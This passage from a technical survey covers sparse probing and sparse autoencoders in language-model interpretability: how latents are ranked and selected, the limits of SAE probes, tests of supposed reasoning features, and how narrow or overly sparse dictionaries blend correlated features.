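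Gurnee and colleagues developed the procedure that most later studies follow. They score each neuron by how well it separates labeled texts that contain the concept from those that don't, keep the $k$ highest-scoring neurons, and refit the probe on those. They then test the probe on held-out texts, and repeat the steps after scoring with other values of $k$ to see how much additional neurons improve it. When a label applies to a whole passage, they average each neuron's activations over the passage. A probe trained on these averages can't distinguish a neuron that responds to all French words from one that responds only to French nouns.

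### Two ways of ranking latents

The simplest score is the difference in means:

$$s_j = \left|\,\bar z_j^{+} - \bar z_j^{-}\,\right|$$

Here $\bar z_j^{+}$ is the average value of latent $j$ over the examples with the concept, and $\bar z_j^{-}$ is its average over the examples without it. A common alternative is to fit one L1-penalized logistic regression on all the latents and rank them by the size of their weights. The difference in means scores each latent separately, whereas the L1 regression can give a latent little or no weight if a correlated latent already predicts the concept.

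Suppose a researcher has 100 passages about sport, 100 about other subjects, and three latents that are each either 0 or 1. "Teams" fires on 80 of the sports passages and 10 of the others. "Scores" fires on 72 of those 80 sports passages and 9 of those 10 others, and nowhere else. Since that is nine-tenths of each group, "scores" adds no information about whether a passage is about sport once the value of "teams" is known. "Swimming" fires only on the 20 sports passages that "teams" misses.

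| Latent | Sports passages | Other passages | Difference in means | L1 weight, $\lambda = 0.05$ | L1 weight, $\lambda = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 80 | 10 | 0.70 | 2.51 | 4.94 |
| Scores | 72 | 9 | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |
| Swimming | 20 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 5.27 |

With $k = 2$, the difference in means selects "teams" and "scores". The refitted probe finds 80 of the 100 sports passages, no more than "teams" alone. The L1 ranking selects "teams" and "swimming", which together find all 100 with the same ten false alarms. The L1 regression gives "scores" a weight of zero at every penalty because, once "teams" is included, the covariance of "scores" with the remaining error is only $0.9\lambda$. Both lists are incomplete, since the first omits "swimming" and the second omits "scores", which separates the classes almost as well as "teams" does.

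As the penalty falls from a high value, the latent with the largest difference in means always enters the L1 regression first, because the slope of the loss with respect to each weight is proportional to that difference when all the weights are zero. But that latent may not end up with the largest weight. Below $\lambda = 0.014$, "swimming" has a larger weight than "teams" because "swimming" never fires on a passage about another subject. A probe with $k = 1$ would then use "swimming" alone and miss 80 of the sports passages.

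Gurnee and colleagues found a similar pattern on a small scale. They measured performance by the F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of a detector's positive answers that are correct. With one neuron, the difference in means had an average F1 of 0.832 and the L1 ranking had 0.818. The L1 ranking was ahead from three neurons on, and with eight it scored 0.906 against 0.890. A single randomly chosen neuron scored 0.573, and eight scored 0.755. The difference in means took about 0.3 seconds and the L1 ranking about 8. A search for the provably best set, limited to one minute, scored 0.831 with one neuron, about the same as the difference in means, and 0.902 with eight, slightly below the L1 ranking.

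Neither ranking was better at every $k$, and the two methods can score similarly while selecting different units. Gurnee and colleagues also kept only the 1,024 neurons with the largest difference in means before they ran the slower methods. A neuron that has no difference in means and helps only in combination with others would therefore have been removed before the L1 regression.

Both rankings also depend on the scale of the latents. If "scores" took the value 2 instead of 1 whenever it fired, its difference in means would double to 1.26 and both methods would select it first. To correct for this, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) divides each latent by its average nonzero value before ranking by difference in means. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) instead rescales every latent to the same variance, keeps those with the largest differences, and fits a series of L1 regressions.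 It then ranks latents by their median position across the fits, on the grounds that L1 weights are biased and change with the number of latents.

Rescaling does not make a sparse probe select redundant latents. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a search for the sparsest probe may miss important neurons that are redundant with others on the dataset. They suggest removing the selected neurons and repeating the search. In the sports example, the probe would select "scores" once "teams" was removed.

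### What precision, recall and $k$ indicate

A probe's errors can suggest how the selected unit differs from the label. According to Gurnee and colleagues, high recall with low precision suggests that the unit responds to something broader than the label, or to several unrelated things, while high precision with low recall suggests that it responds to something narrower. In the largest model they studied, Pythia 6.9B, a probe for passive verbs selected a neuron that fired on all of them but also on neighboring prepositions and some other participles. A probe for verbs in general selected a neuron that fired on most verbs but not on passive ones.

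These scores are only as informative as the negative examples. One neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but less than half of its activations were on such titles, and the rest were on section titles. The negatives were drawn at random from all other tokens, so section titles were too rare among them to affect the score much.

When a probe works poorly with one neuron but well with several, the result also has more than one possible explanation. The concept may be in superposition. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons that each responded to many unrelated phrases, but whose sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else. The concept may instead be a union of narrower ones, as when separate neurons respond to different kinds of athlete. Or it may be a combination, as when neurons for "living", "female" and "plays soccer" jointly identify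 living female soccer players. Checking which neurons fire together can reveal a union, since each athlete activates only one of the neurons, but it does not distinguish superposition from combination.

How well a unit predicts a concept is also a poor guide to how much the model depends on that unit. When Gurnee and colleagues switched off a neuron that fired on French text, loss on French rose by 8% in their smallest model but only 0.2% in the largest. Switching off neurons that predicted facts about people, such as their occupations, had very little effect on the model's answers about those facts.

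### SAE probes against ordinary probes

If SAE latents match a model's concepts better than neurons do, a probe that uses a few latents should have an advantage when labels are scarce or unreliable. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, from recognizing front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. Most of their experiments used Gemma 2 9B. For each SAE probe, they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose mean activation at the last token differed most between the two classes, then fitted an L1-regularized logistic regression on them. The baselines were five methods trained directly on the model's activations, including ordinary logistic regression and small neural networks.

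They tested the probes under four difficult conditions: few training examples (as few as two), unbalanced classes, wrong labels for up to half of the examples, and test texts that differed systematically from the training texts. They measured each probe by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

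Comparing the best of many SAE probes with a single baseline would favor SAEs by chance alone. So in most conditions, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method with the best validation score for each task, once with SAE probes among the options and once without, and compared the test scores of the two choices. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. With scarce data or unbalanced classes, adding SAE probes brought no meaningful average gain. When the labels were noisy or the test texts differed from the training texts, validation scores were no longer a fair basis for choosing a method, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe had no advantage under label noise, and it often did worse on the eight tasks with altered test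 texts.

An apparent gain for SAE probes shrank when the baseline improved. On 60 of the tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues let the SAE probe use each latent's maximum over all tokens instead of its value at the last one. Its win rate against a last-token baseline rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. When the baseline could also use all the tokens, the win rate fell to 8.7%.

These tasks have imperfect labels, and nobody knows which concepts the model represents. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids both problems by generating artificial activations from known features. Ordinary probes for the 4,096 most frequent features had an average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. Bad labels are therefore unlikely to explain the gap in real models. Researchers also use sparse probing to benchmark dictionaries, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a version based on the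 same 113 tasks.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) finds that ordinary probes fail on new combinations of familiar concepts when a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Two different sets of concepts can then produce the same activation, and if the label applies to only one set, no linear rule on the activation can classify both correctly.

In experiments by Kantamneni and colleagues, a very small probe had an advantage on sentences that seemed to be mislabelled. They suspected that a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences contained many wrong labels, and a vote among three language models disagreed with about a quarter of 1,000 labels. Measured against the models' votes, all the probes had similar overall accuracy. But on the sentences with apparently wrong labels, a probe with one latent did better than a probe with 128, which did better than logistic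 regression. This is probably because a probe with one weight has little capacity to learn the errors in its training labels.

### Pruning latents that looked spurious

Kantamneni and colleagues considered two explanations for the poor results on altered texts. The probes might rely on latents that predicted the label only by coincidence in the training data. Or the latents might be relevant but stop working on the altered texts.

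Their data contained accidents of the first kind. The best latent for distinguishing AI-written from human text had an AUC of 0.82 and responded mainly to punctuation. In that dataset, AI text more often ended with a period and human text with a space. Another latent separated several categories of news with an AUC of about 0.99, although its description concerned mathematical and programming notation. Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that it was responding to the length of the text. Ordinary logistic regression on the AI-text task also responded most strongly to punctuation, so that problem could be found without an SAE.

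To test the first explanation, they took three tasks on which SAE probes had generalized badly and, for each task, kept the eight latents with the largest difference in means. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a description of each latent from examples. OpenAI's o1 then ranked the descriptions by relevance to the task, with instructions to rank latents lower if they seemed likely to mislead on the altered texts. If irrelevant latents were the main problem, a probe that used only the top-ranked ones should have generalized much better.

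Pruning the probe from eight latents to one slightly improved its generalization on two tasks. AUC on altered texts rose by 0.024 for detecting the phrase "living room" and by 0.052 for judging whether a sentence answers a question. Pruning failed on the third task, recognizing politicians, which Kantamneni and colleagues took to mean that the task needs all eight latents. Even the successful cases recovered only a small part of the performance lost on altered texts, so they rejected spurious latents as the main explanation for the loss.

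In the "living room" task, the top-ranked latent, described as responding to mentions of living rooms, had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on the altered test set, which was in French. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent responded most strongly to English and not at all to French. Pruning could help little, because none of the eight latents had an AUC above 0.65 on the French texts. The best of them was the one o1 had ranked last, with a description about laboratory equipment.

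This supports their conclusion if "spurious" means irrelevant to the task. In a wider sense, the latent did depend on a correlation in the training data, because every training example that mentioned a living room did so in English. No ranking of latents on that data could therefore favor a latent for the concept over one for the English phrase. The pruning test could not distinguish the two either, because a description such as "mentions of living rooms" fits both, but a few French training examples could have done so.

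### Why a sparse method may prefer a simple cue

When the concept is a complicated behavior, a sparse probe may be even more likely to choose a latent for a recurring phrase instead. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this case. Several earlier studies had looked for reasoning features by comparing latents on step-by-step solutions and on other text. But step-by-step solutions also contain many instances of words like "wait" and "let", so the same comparison would also select a latent for one of those words.

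Their model of an activation during reasoning has two parts:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The first part is the cue, such as the word "wait", which always has the same direction $v_1$ and strength $a$. The second is the behavior, which varies with the problem and the wording. Ma and colleagues represent it by a random vector $g$ spread evenly over $m$ other directions that are perpendicular to each other and to $v_1$. The average squared length of $g$ is 1, so each of its coordinates has a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{m}$. They assume that the dictionary contains all of these directions, so any error must come from the sparsity penalty.

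The L1 penalty shrinks each coordinate by $\lambda/2$, just as it does for a single latent, so the cue keeps a value of $a - \lambda/2$. The behavior loses most of its coordinates once $m$ is large, since nearly all of them are smaller than $\lambda/2$. Ma and colleagues prove that the expected squared size of what remains is at most

$$b^2\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2b}$$

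For example, let $a = b = 1$, so that the cue and the behavior are equally strong overall, and let $\lambda = 0.5$. The code keeps 56% of the cue's squared size however large $m$ is. It keeps 42% of the behavior's squared size if the behavior covers 4 directions, 8% if it covers 25, and 0.2% if it covers 100.

A TopK encoder has the same preference because it can activate only $K$ features at a time, not because of shrinkage. The expected share of the behavior that it captures is at most $\tfrac{K}{m}\,(2\ln 2m + 2)$, where $m$ is the number of directions. For $K = 10$ and $m = 1{,}000$, this bound is about 17%.

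This mechanism, unlike absorption, does not require one concept to imply another. The two parts merely occur together, and the result depends on how many directions each one needs. The assumption of a perfect dictionary is optimistic, because real dictionaries contain many overlapping directions. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that such overlap necessarily violates the irrepresentable condition, so the L1 penalty would cause selection errors as well as shrinkage.

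The theorem's weak point is its assumption that no single direction represents reasoning, which follows from $g$ having no preferred direction. If reasoning activations also shared one direction meaning "this is reasoning", the code would preserve it as easily as it preserves the cue. Each coordinate of $g$ is also zero on average, so a ranking by difference in means would pick the cue even without a sparsity penalty. Ma and colleagues present the analysis as motivation for their experiments, and it should be read only that way. It explains how a cue could displace a behavior, but whether reasoning is spread out in this way is an empirical question.

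### Testing supposed reasoning features

Ma and colleagues define a genuine reasoning feature as one that fires on text that involves reasoning, does not fire on other text that uses similar wording, and still fires when someone rephrases the reasoning without changing its logic. They looked for such features in six models, using two collections of step-by-step solutions and a sample of general web text for contrast.

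They took each latent's maximum value in 64-token passages and ranked the latents by Cohen's $d$, the difference in means divided by the within-group standard deviation. They kept the top 100 for each combination of model, layer and dataset. In the 14 main combinations, the average $d$ of these candidates was between 0.68 and 1.04, conventionally a medium to large difference.

They then found the words and short phrases that activated each candidate most and inserted a few of them into web text. In the main combinations, this raised the activation of 45–90% of the candidates by at least 0.2 standard deviations. The lowest figure among the other models was 43%, for two Gemma 2 models. They compared insertion methods in detail for only one combination, where putting words at the start of the text worked best for about 70% of the latents.

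The headline range includes effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations, which are weak evidence that a latent detects only words. Ma and colleagues also counted the strongest result from several insertion methods. Large effects, of at least 0.8 standard deviations, occurred for 23–66% of the candidates in the main combinations and for at most 8% in the Gemma 2 models. Even a large effect shows only that the words are sufficient to activate the latent, which might also respond to reasoning.

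For each combination, up to 20 of the candidate latents that did not respond to inserted words went through a second test. Gemini 3 Pro examined the texts that activated a latent, proposed an explanation, and wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first was non-reasoning text that raised the latent's activation above half of its maximum on the reasoning texts. The second was a paraphrase of a reasoning text that kept the meaning but reduced the activation below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to produce three of each, and then gave a verdict.

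None of the 248 latents in the main combinations passed, and Gemini reported high confidence in 236 of those verdicts. Another 117 latents from three other models failed. Many of the latents fired on phrases that introduce a plan, such as "Let's break down", or on formal academic phrasing. In one combination, Ma and colleagues also ranked the candidates by AUC and by how often they fired, instead of by Cohen's $d$, and got the same result.

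This is strong evidence that firing more on reasoning text is not enough to make a latent a reasoning feature, but it is weaker evidence about whether reasoning features exist, partly because the requirements are so strict. Gurnee and colleagues' French neuron also fires on French names in other languages, and many of their programming language neurons do not fire on comments. An adversary with ten rounds might find counterexamples for those neurons too, although most researchers would still call them French and code detectors. Running the same test on latents for simple, well-understood concepts would show how many of the failures are specific to reasoning.

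The candidates were also limited to the top 100 latents, so if the ranking favors cues, it might have excluded a latent that follows reasoning less conspicuously. Ma and colleagues say that their results do not rule out latents that respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning. The results also do not rule out reasoning that many latents represent jointly or that the model represents nonlinearly.

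They also amplified three of the top candidates in Gemma 3 12B and measured the model's accuracy on difficult mathematics and science questions. Accuracy never improved, and on the science questions it fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. They rightly give this result little weight, because strong amplification of almost any direction can disrupt a model. Amplifying a latent for "wait" could also change how long a model deliberates even if the latent doesn't represent deliberation.

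### Reading a list of selected latents

A sparse probe on an SAE outputs a short list of latents with descriptions and weights, which readers can easily mistake for an account of how the model represents the concept. An elastic-net probe from 2026, trained to recognize statements about AI and computers, kept 82 of about 16,000 latents. Its data were 64 pairs of sentences. One pair, for example, had a sentence about neural networks learning from data and another about students learning from textbooks. A preliminary ranking reduced the latents to 2,000. Cross-validation then set the elastic net's squared penalty to zero, so the final probe was an L1 regression, without the grouping effect that helps keep correlated latents from being dropped.

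The probe classified all of its training sentences correctly and 88.5% of the validation sentences. So some weighted sum of the 82 latents distinguishes the two kinds of sentence fairly well, at least in sentences written the same way as these. The reported accuracy, precision and recall match a validation set of only 26 sentences with three errors, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 96%.

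The count of 82 is weak evidence of how many latents the concept involves. An L1 regression generally keeps no more variables than it has training examples, and this one had about 100 sentences. With 2,000 candidate latents, many other sets would also have separated those sentences perfectly.

The order of the list is no more reliable. The largest weight, 0.047, belongs to a latent described as "references to innovation and technology development". The latent described as referring to artificial intelligence comes twelfth, with a weight of 0.013. It may be a poor detector of AI, or most of its weight may have gone to correlated latents for software and technology, as all of the weight for "scores" went to "teams". Measuring its difference in means, or training a probe without the correlated latents, would help decide between these explanations.

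The eighth-largest weight is negative and belongs to a latent whose description mentions fortune cookies. The description may be wrong, the latent may have fired by chance on a few of the contrasting sentences, or it may offset errors from other latents. Refitting the probe on random halves of the data would show whether the latent still gets a large negative weight, though a latent that reflects a consistent quirk of the dataset would too. New sentence pairs in which people use computers, or in which AI appears in an emotional story, would test whether the probe detects AI or just the absence of human activity.

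When the probe's creator subtracted the weighted sum of all the selected latents' directions from a Gemma model's activations at very high strength, the model described itself as a woman of the sea and the moon, yet still said yes when asked whether it was an AI. The combined direction clearly affected the output, but finding out what any one latent contributed would require changing that latent separately.

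## How dictionaries blend correlated concepts when capacity is short

A sparse probe selects from existing latents, so its results also depend on how well those latents match the model's features. SAE training can produce blended latents when the dictionary is short of capacity, either because it has fewer latents than the model has features or because it has enough latents but activates too few at once. In both cases, the reconstruction omits some features, and a latent for a different feature can partly compensate by shifting its direction toward them.

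### Too few latents

Consider a parent that occurs alone on 30% of tokens and together with its child on 10%. Their directions, $w_p$ and $w_c$, are perpendicular and of unit length, and each concept has strength 1 when present. The dictionary has a single latent with no bias, and it uses the same unit-length direction for encoding and decoding (tied weights). If that direction lies at an angle $\theta$ from the parent toward the child, it is

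$$\ell = \cos\theta\; w_p + \sin\theta\; w_c$$

The reconstruction of an activation $x$ is $(\ell \cdot x)\,\ell$, so the squared error is $\|x\|^2 - (\ell \cdot x)^2$. This equals $\sin^2\theta$ when the parent is alone and $1 - \sin 2\theta$ when both are present. The expected error is therefore

$$0.3\,\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

which is smallest where $\tan 2\theta = 2/3$, or $\theta \approx 17°$.

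| Direction of the latent | Error, parent alone | Error, both present | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
| Tilted 17° toward the child | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.070 |
| Equal mixture (45°) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.150 |

For small angles, the error that tilting adds grows with the square of the angle, while the error it removes grows in proportion to the angle. Some tilt therefore reduces the total error if the child ever occurs. At the best angle $\theta$, $\tan 2\theta$ equals twice the frequency of parent and child together divided by the frequency of the parent alone. If the two frequencies in the example were reversed, the best angle would be 40°, close to the 45° of an equal mixture.

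The tilted latent's value is 0.96 when only the parent is present and 1.25 when the child is present too. Someone who labeled this latent with the parent concept would conclude that the parent is 30% stronger on tokens that contain the child, although the parent's strength never changes.

The blog post *Feature Hedging: Another way correlated features break SAEs* (2025) gives an equivalent formula and attributes the tilt to squaring the error, which penalizes one large error more than several small ones. If training minimized the length of the error without squaring it, the loss in this example would be 0.100 for the parent's direction and 0.154 for the tilted one. But when the child accompanies the parent most of the time, a mixture has the lowest loss whether or not the error is squared.

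In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested the effect by training one-latent SAEs on two perpendicular features. The SAEs had biases and separate encoder and decoder directions. Feature A appeared in 25% of inputs, and how often feature B appeared depended on whether A was present.

| Relation | B when A is present | B when A is absent | Correlation | B's share in the latent for A | Effect of a stronger L1 penalty |
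|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | 0 | None | None needed |
| B implies A | 20% | 0% | 0.40 | Positive | No help |
| Positive correlation | 20% | 10% | 0.13 | Positive | Can remove B |
| Negative correlation | 10% | 20% | −0.11 | Negative | No help |

The signs follow from a short calculation. Suppose the latent is 1 when A is present and 0 otherwise. The best reconstruction of B is its average strength in each case. The decoder bias supplies the average for inputs without A, and the latent adds the difference between the two averages. That difference is 0, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1 in the four rows. In the second row, the trained latent contained about a quarter as much of B as of A, slightly more than the predicted 0.2, probably because the encoder tilted as well.

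The same calculation predicts that the bias contains B at a strength of 0.2 in the independent case, and Chanin and colleagues found this value. They describe the bias as a latent that is always on, which makes every feature its child.

The L1 penalty helps prevent blending only when blending makes the latent active more often. When A and B are positively correlated, an encoder that contains some of B also responds to inputs with B alone, which increases the penalty. An L1 coefficient of 0.1 removed the blending, while 0.001 did not. If B implies A, there are no inputs with B alone, so blending adds no activity. Blending in a negative share of B doesn't add activity either.

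When the researchers added a second latent, the SAE recovered both features perfectly in the two cases of ordinary correlation, even with the smaller L1 coefficient, so the shortage of latents had caused the hedging. For parent and child features, however, a second latent tends to replace hedging with absorption, in which the parent's latent does not activate when the child's does.

### Measuring hedging in a language model

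Researchers can't measure the tilt directly in a real model because they don't know its features, so Chanin and colleagues instead added latents to a trained SAE and observed how the old ones changed. If a new latent takes over a missing feature that an old latent partly contained, the old latent should lose that part, and its decoder direction should change along the new latent's direction. They used the decoder because absorption changes the parent latent's encoder but not its decoder.

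Their measure, the hedging degree, compares two copies of an SAE with $L$ latents. One copy receives $N$ new latents, and both then train on the same additional text. Let $\delta_i$ be the difference between the two copies in the decoder direction of old latent $i$. The hedging degree is

$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\|P_{new}\,\delta_i\| - \|P_{rand}\,\delta_i\|\Big)$$

where $P_{new}$ projects onto the space spanned by the new latents and $P_{rand}$ projects onto the space spanned by $N$ random directions. A value above zero means that the old latents changed along the new ones more than random directions would account for.

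In most of their experiments, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to SAEs trained on layer 12 of Google's language model Gemma-2-2B. Each SAE trained on 250 million tokens before the addition and another 250 million after. They varied the width from 128 to 65,536 latents. The hedging degree was much higher in narrow SAEs, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it stayed above zero at the largest width. L0, which ranged from about 5 to 200, mattered much less, although the hedging degree of BatchTopK SAEs was somewhat higher when L0 was very low. The choice of layer had no large effect. The hedging degree was also higher in BatchTopK SAEs than in L1 SAEs, perhaps because the L1 penalty suppresses some blending of positively correlated features.

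Part of the decline with width may come from the measure itself. Adding 64 latents enlarges an SAE of width 128 by half, but one of width 65,536 by only 0.1%. Most latents in the wider SAE probably have no connection to the new ones, which lowers the average even if each latent still contains parts of many other missing features. The result also depends on the number of new latents. In an SAE of width 8,192, the hedging degree rose with that number up to about 250.

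The blog post describes an easier-to-interpret version of the experiment, in which an SAE on the same layer started with 64 latents and grew by 64 at a time to 512. At each step, about 40–50% of the change in the old latents lay in the space spanned by the new ones, compared with about 2% for a space spanned by 64 random directions. This is strong evidence that very narrow SAEs blend features, but most published SAEs are far wider.

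Chanin and colleagues also looked at one latent added to an SAE of width 8,192. It responded to links to CSS files, which control the appearance of web pages. The old latent that lost the most in the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links. This fits the parent-and-child account, though it is only one example.

### Too few active latents

A dictionary with a latent for every feature can still blend them if its L0 is too low. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) demonstrated this with five perpendicular features, each present in 40% of inputs, so two were active on average. One of them, $f_0$, had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 learned all five features.

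They then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. This was only one active latent in ten too few, but training still moved the SAE away from the correct solution. The latents for the other four features each took on some of $f_0$ but none of each other's features. They took on a negative amount of $f_0$ when the correlation was −0.4, and none when it was zero. The blending increased as L0 fell, and below 1.7 the latents hardly resembled the features.

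Blending could be a widespread problem because most pairs of specific concepts rarely occur together, which makes them negatively correlated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest, for example, that a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter".

They also prove that the correct dictionary is unstable under certain assumptions. The features are perpendicular, the dictionary has one tied latent for each, there are no biases, and the encoder is TopK. Suppose that on some inputs latent $i$ is among the top $K$ while feature $j$ is present but its latent misses the cut. If latent $i$ takes on a small amount $\varepsilon$ of feature $j$, the expected squared error changes by about

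$$-2\,\varepsilon\,P\,E[m_i m_j]$$

where $P$ is the probability of such inputs and $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the strengths of the two features on them. All the costs of the change are proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, as in the one-latent example, so a small enough tilt always reduces the error. The correct dictionary is therefore not even a local minimum, and training would leave it even if it started there. The theorem does not establish how far the latents will move or where they will settle.

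The formula also does not explain why the blending followed the sign of the correlation. Strengths are positive, so the formula always favors a positive mixture. Suppose two features each occur alone on 30% of tokens and together on 10%, a correlation of −0.25. If only one latent can be active, the best tied dictionary without biases leaves one latent correct and tilts the other 17° toward the first feature, which again lowers the expected error from 0.100 to 0.070. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso remark that correlation determines the sign of $E[m_i m_j]$, but an average of positive products cannot be negative.

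The difference probably comes from two properties of the trained SAEs that the theorem does not include. They had a decoder bias, which can supply the average contribution of the latents that BatchTopK drops. BatchTopK also compares latents across a whole batch, so whether it drops a weak latent depends little on what else is active on the same input. Under those conditions, blending two features helps only if they are correlated, meaning that one is more or less common than usual when the other is present. Ordinary TopK selects the strongest latents on each input separately, so its blending might not follow the same signs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect their results to apply to TopK but did not test this.

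A larger experiment used 50 perpendicular features with a random mixture of positive and negative correlations and a true L0 of 11. An SAE with 50 latents learned every feature when its L0 was also 11. With an L0 of 5, every latent blended features, and the latents for frequent features were affected most. With an L0 of 18, some latents were wrong but many were still correct.

An L0 that is too high causes errors for a different reason. The SAE can then use more latents than there are active features, so several dictionaries reconstruct the data almost perfectly, and training may settle on a wrong one. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, a blog post about a similar model with 20 features, reports no systematic hedging when L0 is too high. In that model, latents for rare features went wrong first when L0 was too high, and those for frequent features did when it was too low.

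Training also corrects an L0 that starts too high more easily than one that starts too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained one SAE whose L0 fell gradually from 20 to the correct value of 11, and it learned the right features. Another, whose L0 rose from 2 to 11, still had many wrong latents at the end. When the correct L0 is unknown, starting too high and reducing it is therefore the better choice.

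### Why plots of sparsity against reconstruction mislead

Researchers proposing new SAE designs usually plot reconstruction error against L0 and favor the design with the lower error at each L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this practice on their 50-feature model by building an SAE from the true features. With L0 limited to 5, the true dictionary had a mean squared error of 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the blended dictionary learned in training. The trained SAEs had lower errors at every L0 below 11, so a researcher relying on such a plot would reject the correct dictionary.

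*The Sparsity vs Reconstruction Tradeoff Illusion*, a blog post on the same model, describes an extreme case in which latents trained with an L0 of 1 had almost no relation to the true features but reconstructed the activations much better than those features did. In the 20-feature model, whose true L0 was 5, the trained dictionary had a reconstruction error of 0.42 at an L0 of 4, compared with 0.53 for the correct dictionary.

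This bias affects comparisons below the true L0. At the true L0 in the 50-feature model, the trained and correct dictionaries were the same, so the plot could not rank one wrongly above the other. But in other experiments, SAEs reconstructed well and still learned poor latents, for reasons unrelated to low L0 or correlation. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used artificial data with independent features and SAE settings matched to the data. Three of the four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

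A single dominant direction can also inflate a dictionary's explained-variance score. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which a few very large activations put up to 99.9% of the variance along one direction. A dictionary can then explain 99.96% of the overall variance while missing 33% of the variance in the other directions.

*SynthSAEBench* uses artificial data that are closer to a real model, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, correlations and parent-child relationships between features, and an average of 34 features active at once. The SAEs were deliberately too narrow, with 4,096 latents. Strengthening the correlations increased the variance that the SAEs explained but slightly reduced how accurately their latents detected features, as expected from hedging. SAEs with a matching pursuit encoder reconstructed the data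 best but recovered features poorly. Matryoshka SAEs, which contain smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones, recovered features best despite poor reconstruction.

### Choosing L0 from the decoder

If reconstruction cannot identify the right L0, another property of the dictionary might. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions:

$$c_{dec} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big|\cos(d_i, d_j)\big|$$

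Here $n$ is the number of latents and $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$. When two otherwise perpendicular decoder directions both contain part of the same feature, they become more similar. If the shared feature has a coefficient of 0.3 in each unit-length direction, their cosine rises from 0 to 0.09. A researcher can therefore train SAEs at several values of L0 and look for the value that gives the lowest $c_{dec}$.

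Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that $c_{dec}$ increases when at least two latents each take on part of the same feature, provided that all the true features are perpendicular. In the 50-feature model, $c_{dec}$ was lowest at the true L0, though the proof does not guarantee this. The minimum stayed roughly at the true L0 when they placed the features in 40 dimensions, which made the feature directions overlap. JumpReLU SAEs gave the same result. Their L0 also tended to stay close to the true value of 11 across a wide range of sparsity penalties, so training partly found that value by itself.

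The correct L0 depends on the width of the dictionary. When the SAE had only 25 latents for the 50 features, $c_{dec}$ was lowest at an L0 near 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most frequent. The latents were also cleanest at this L0, but they still contained parts of the features that had no latent, so choosing L0 well does not remove the hedging caused by a narrow dictionary.

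$c_{dec}$ is an imperfect measure of blending. If each latent blends in a different missing feature, the latents may remain perpendicular, which keeps $c_{dec}$ low. A correct dictionary can also have a higher $c_{dec}$, because the model's own features may overlap. Prieto and colleagues found such overlap between words that occur together, so the dictionary with the lowest $c_{dec}$ might separate features more than the model does.

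Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B at many values of L0. They compared $c_{dec}$ with the performance of sparse probes on the classification tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues. At layer 5, $c_{dec}$ was high when L0 was very low, fell to an "elbow" at an L0 of about 200, and then stayed nearly flat over a wide range. The probes performed best near the elbow. For Llama-3.2-1B, the elbow and the best probe performance were also at an L0 of about 200, and $c_{dec}$ had a clearer minimum.

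At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, $c_{dec}$ was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK SAEs and 250–300 for JumpReLU SAEs. Most of the public SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso surveyed have an L0 below 100. They conclude that most SAEs in current use have too low an L0.

The agreement between $c_{dec}$ and the probes is useful evidence about the true L0 because the probes use labels and $c_{dec}$ does not, but it is still indirect. In the toy model, the minimum of $c_{dec}$ was at the correct L0, but at layer 5 the minimum was in the flat region, so the researchers relied on the elbow instead. A sparse probe may also improve with L0 for reasons other than cleaner latents. In *SynthSAEBench*, for example, a higher L0 increased the recall of individual latents and reduced their precision, and the best balance between the two may not be at the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using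 $c_{dec}$ alongside other tests, mainly to rule out values that are clearly too low.

### From toy models to real ones

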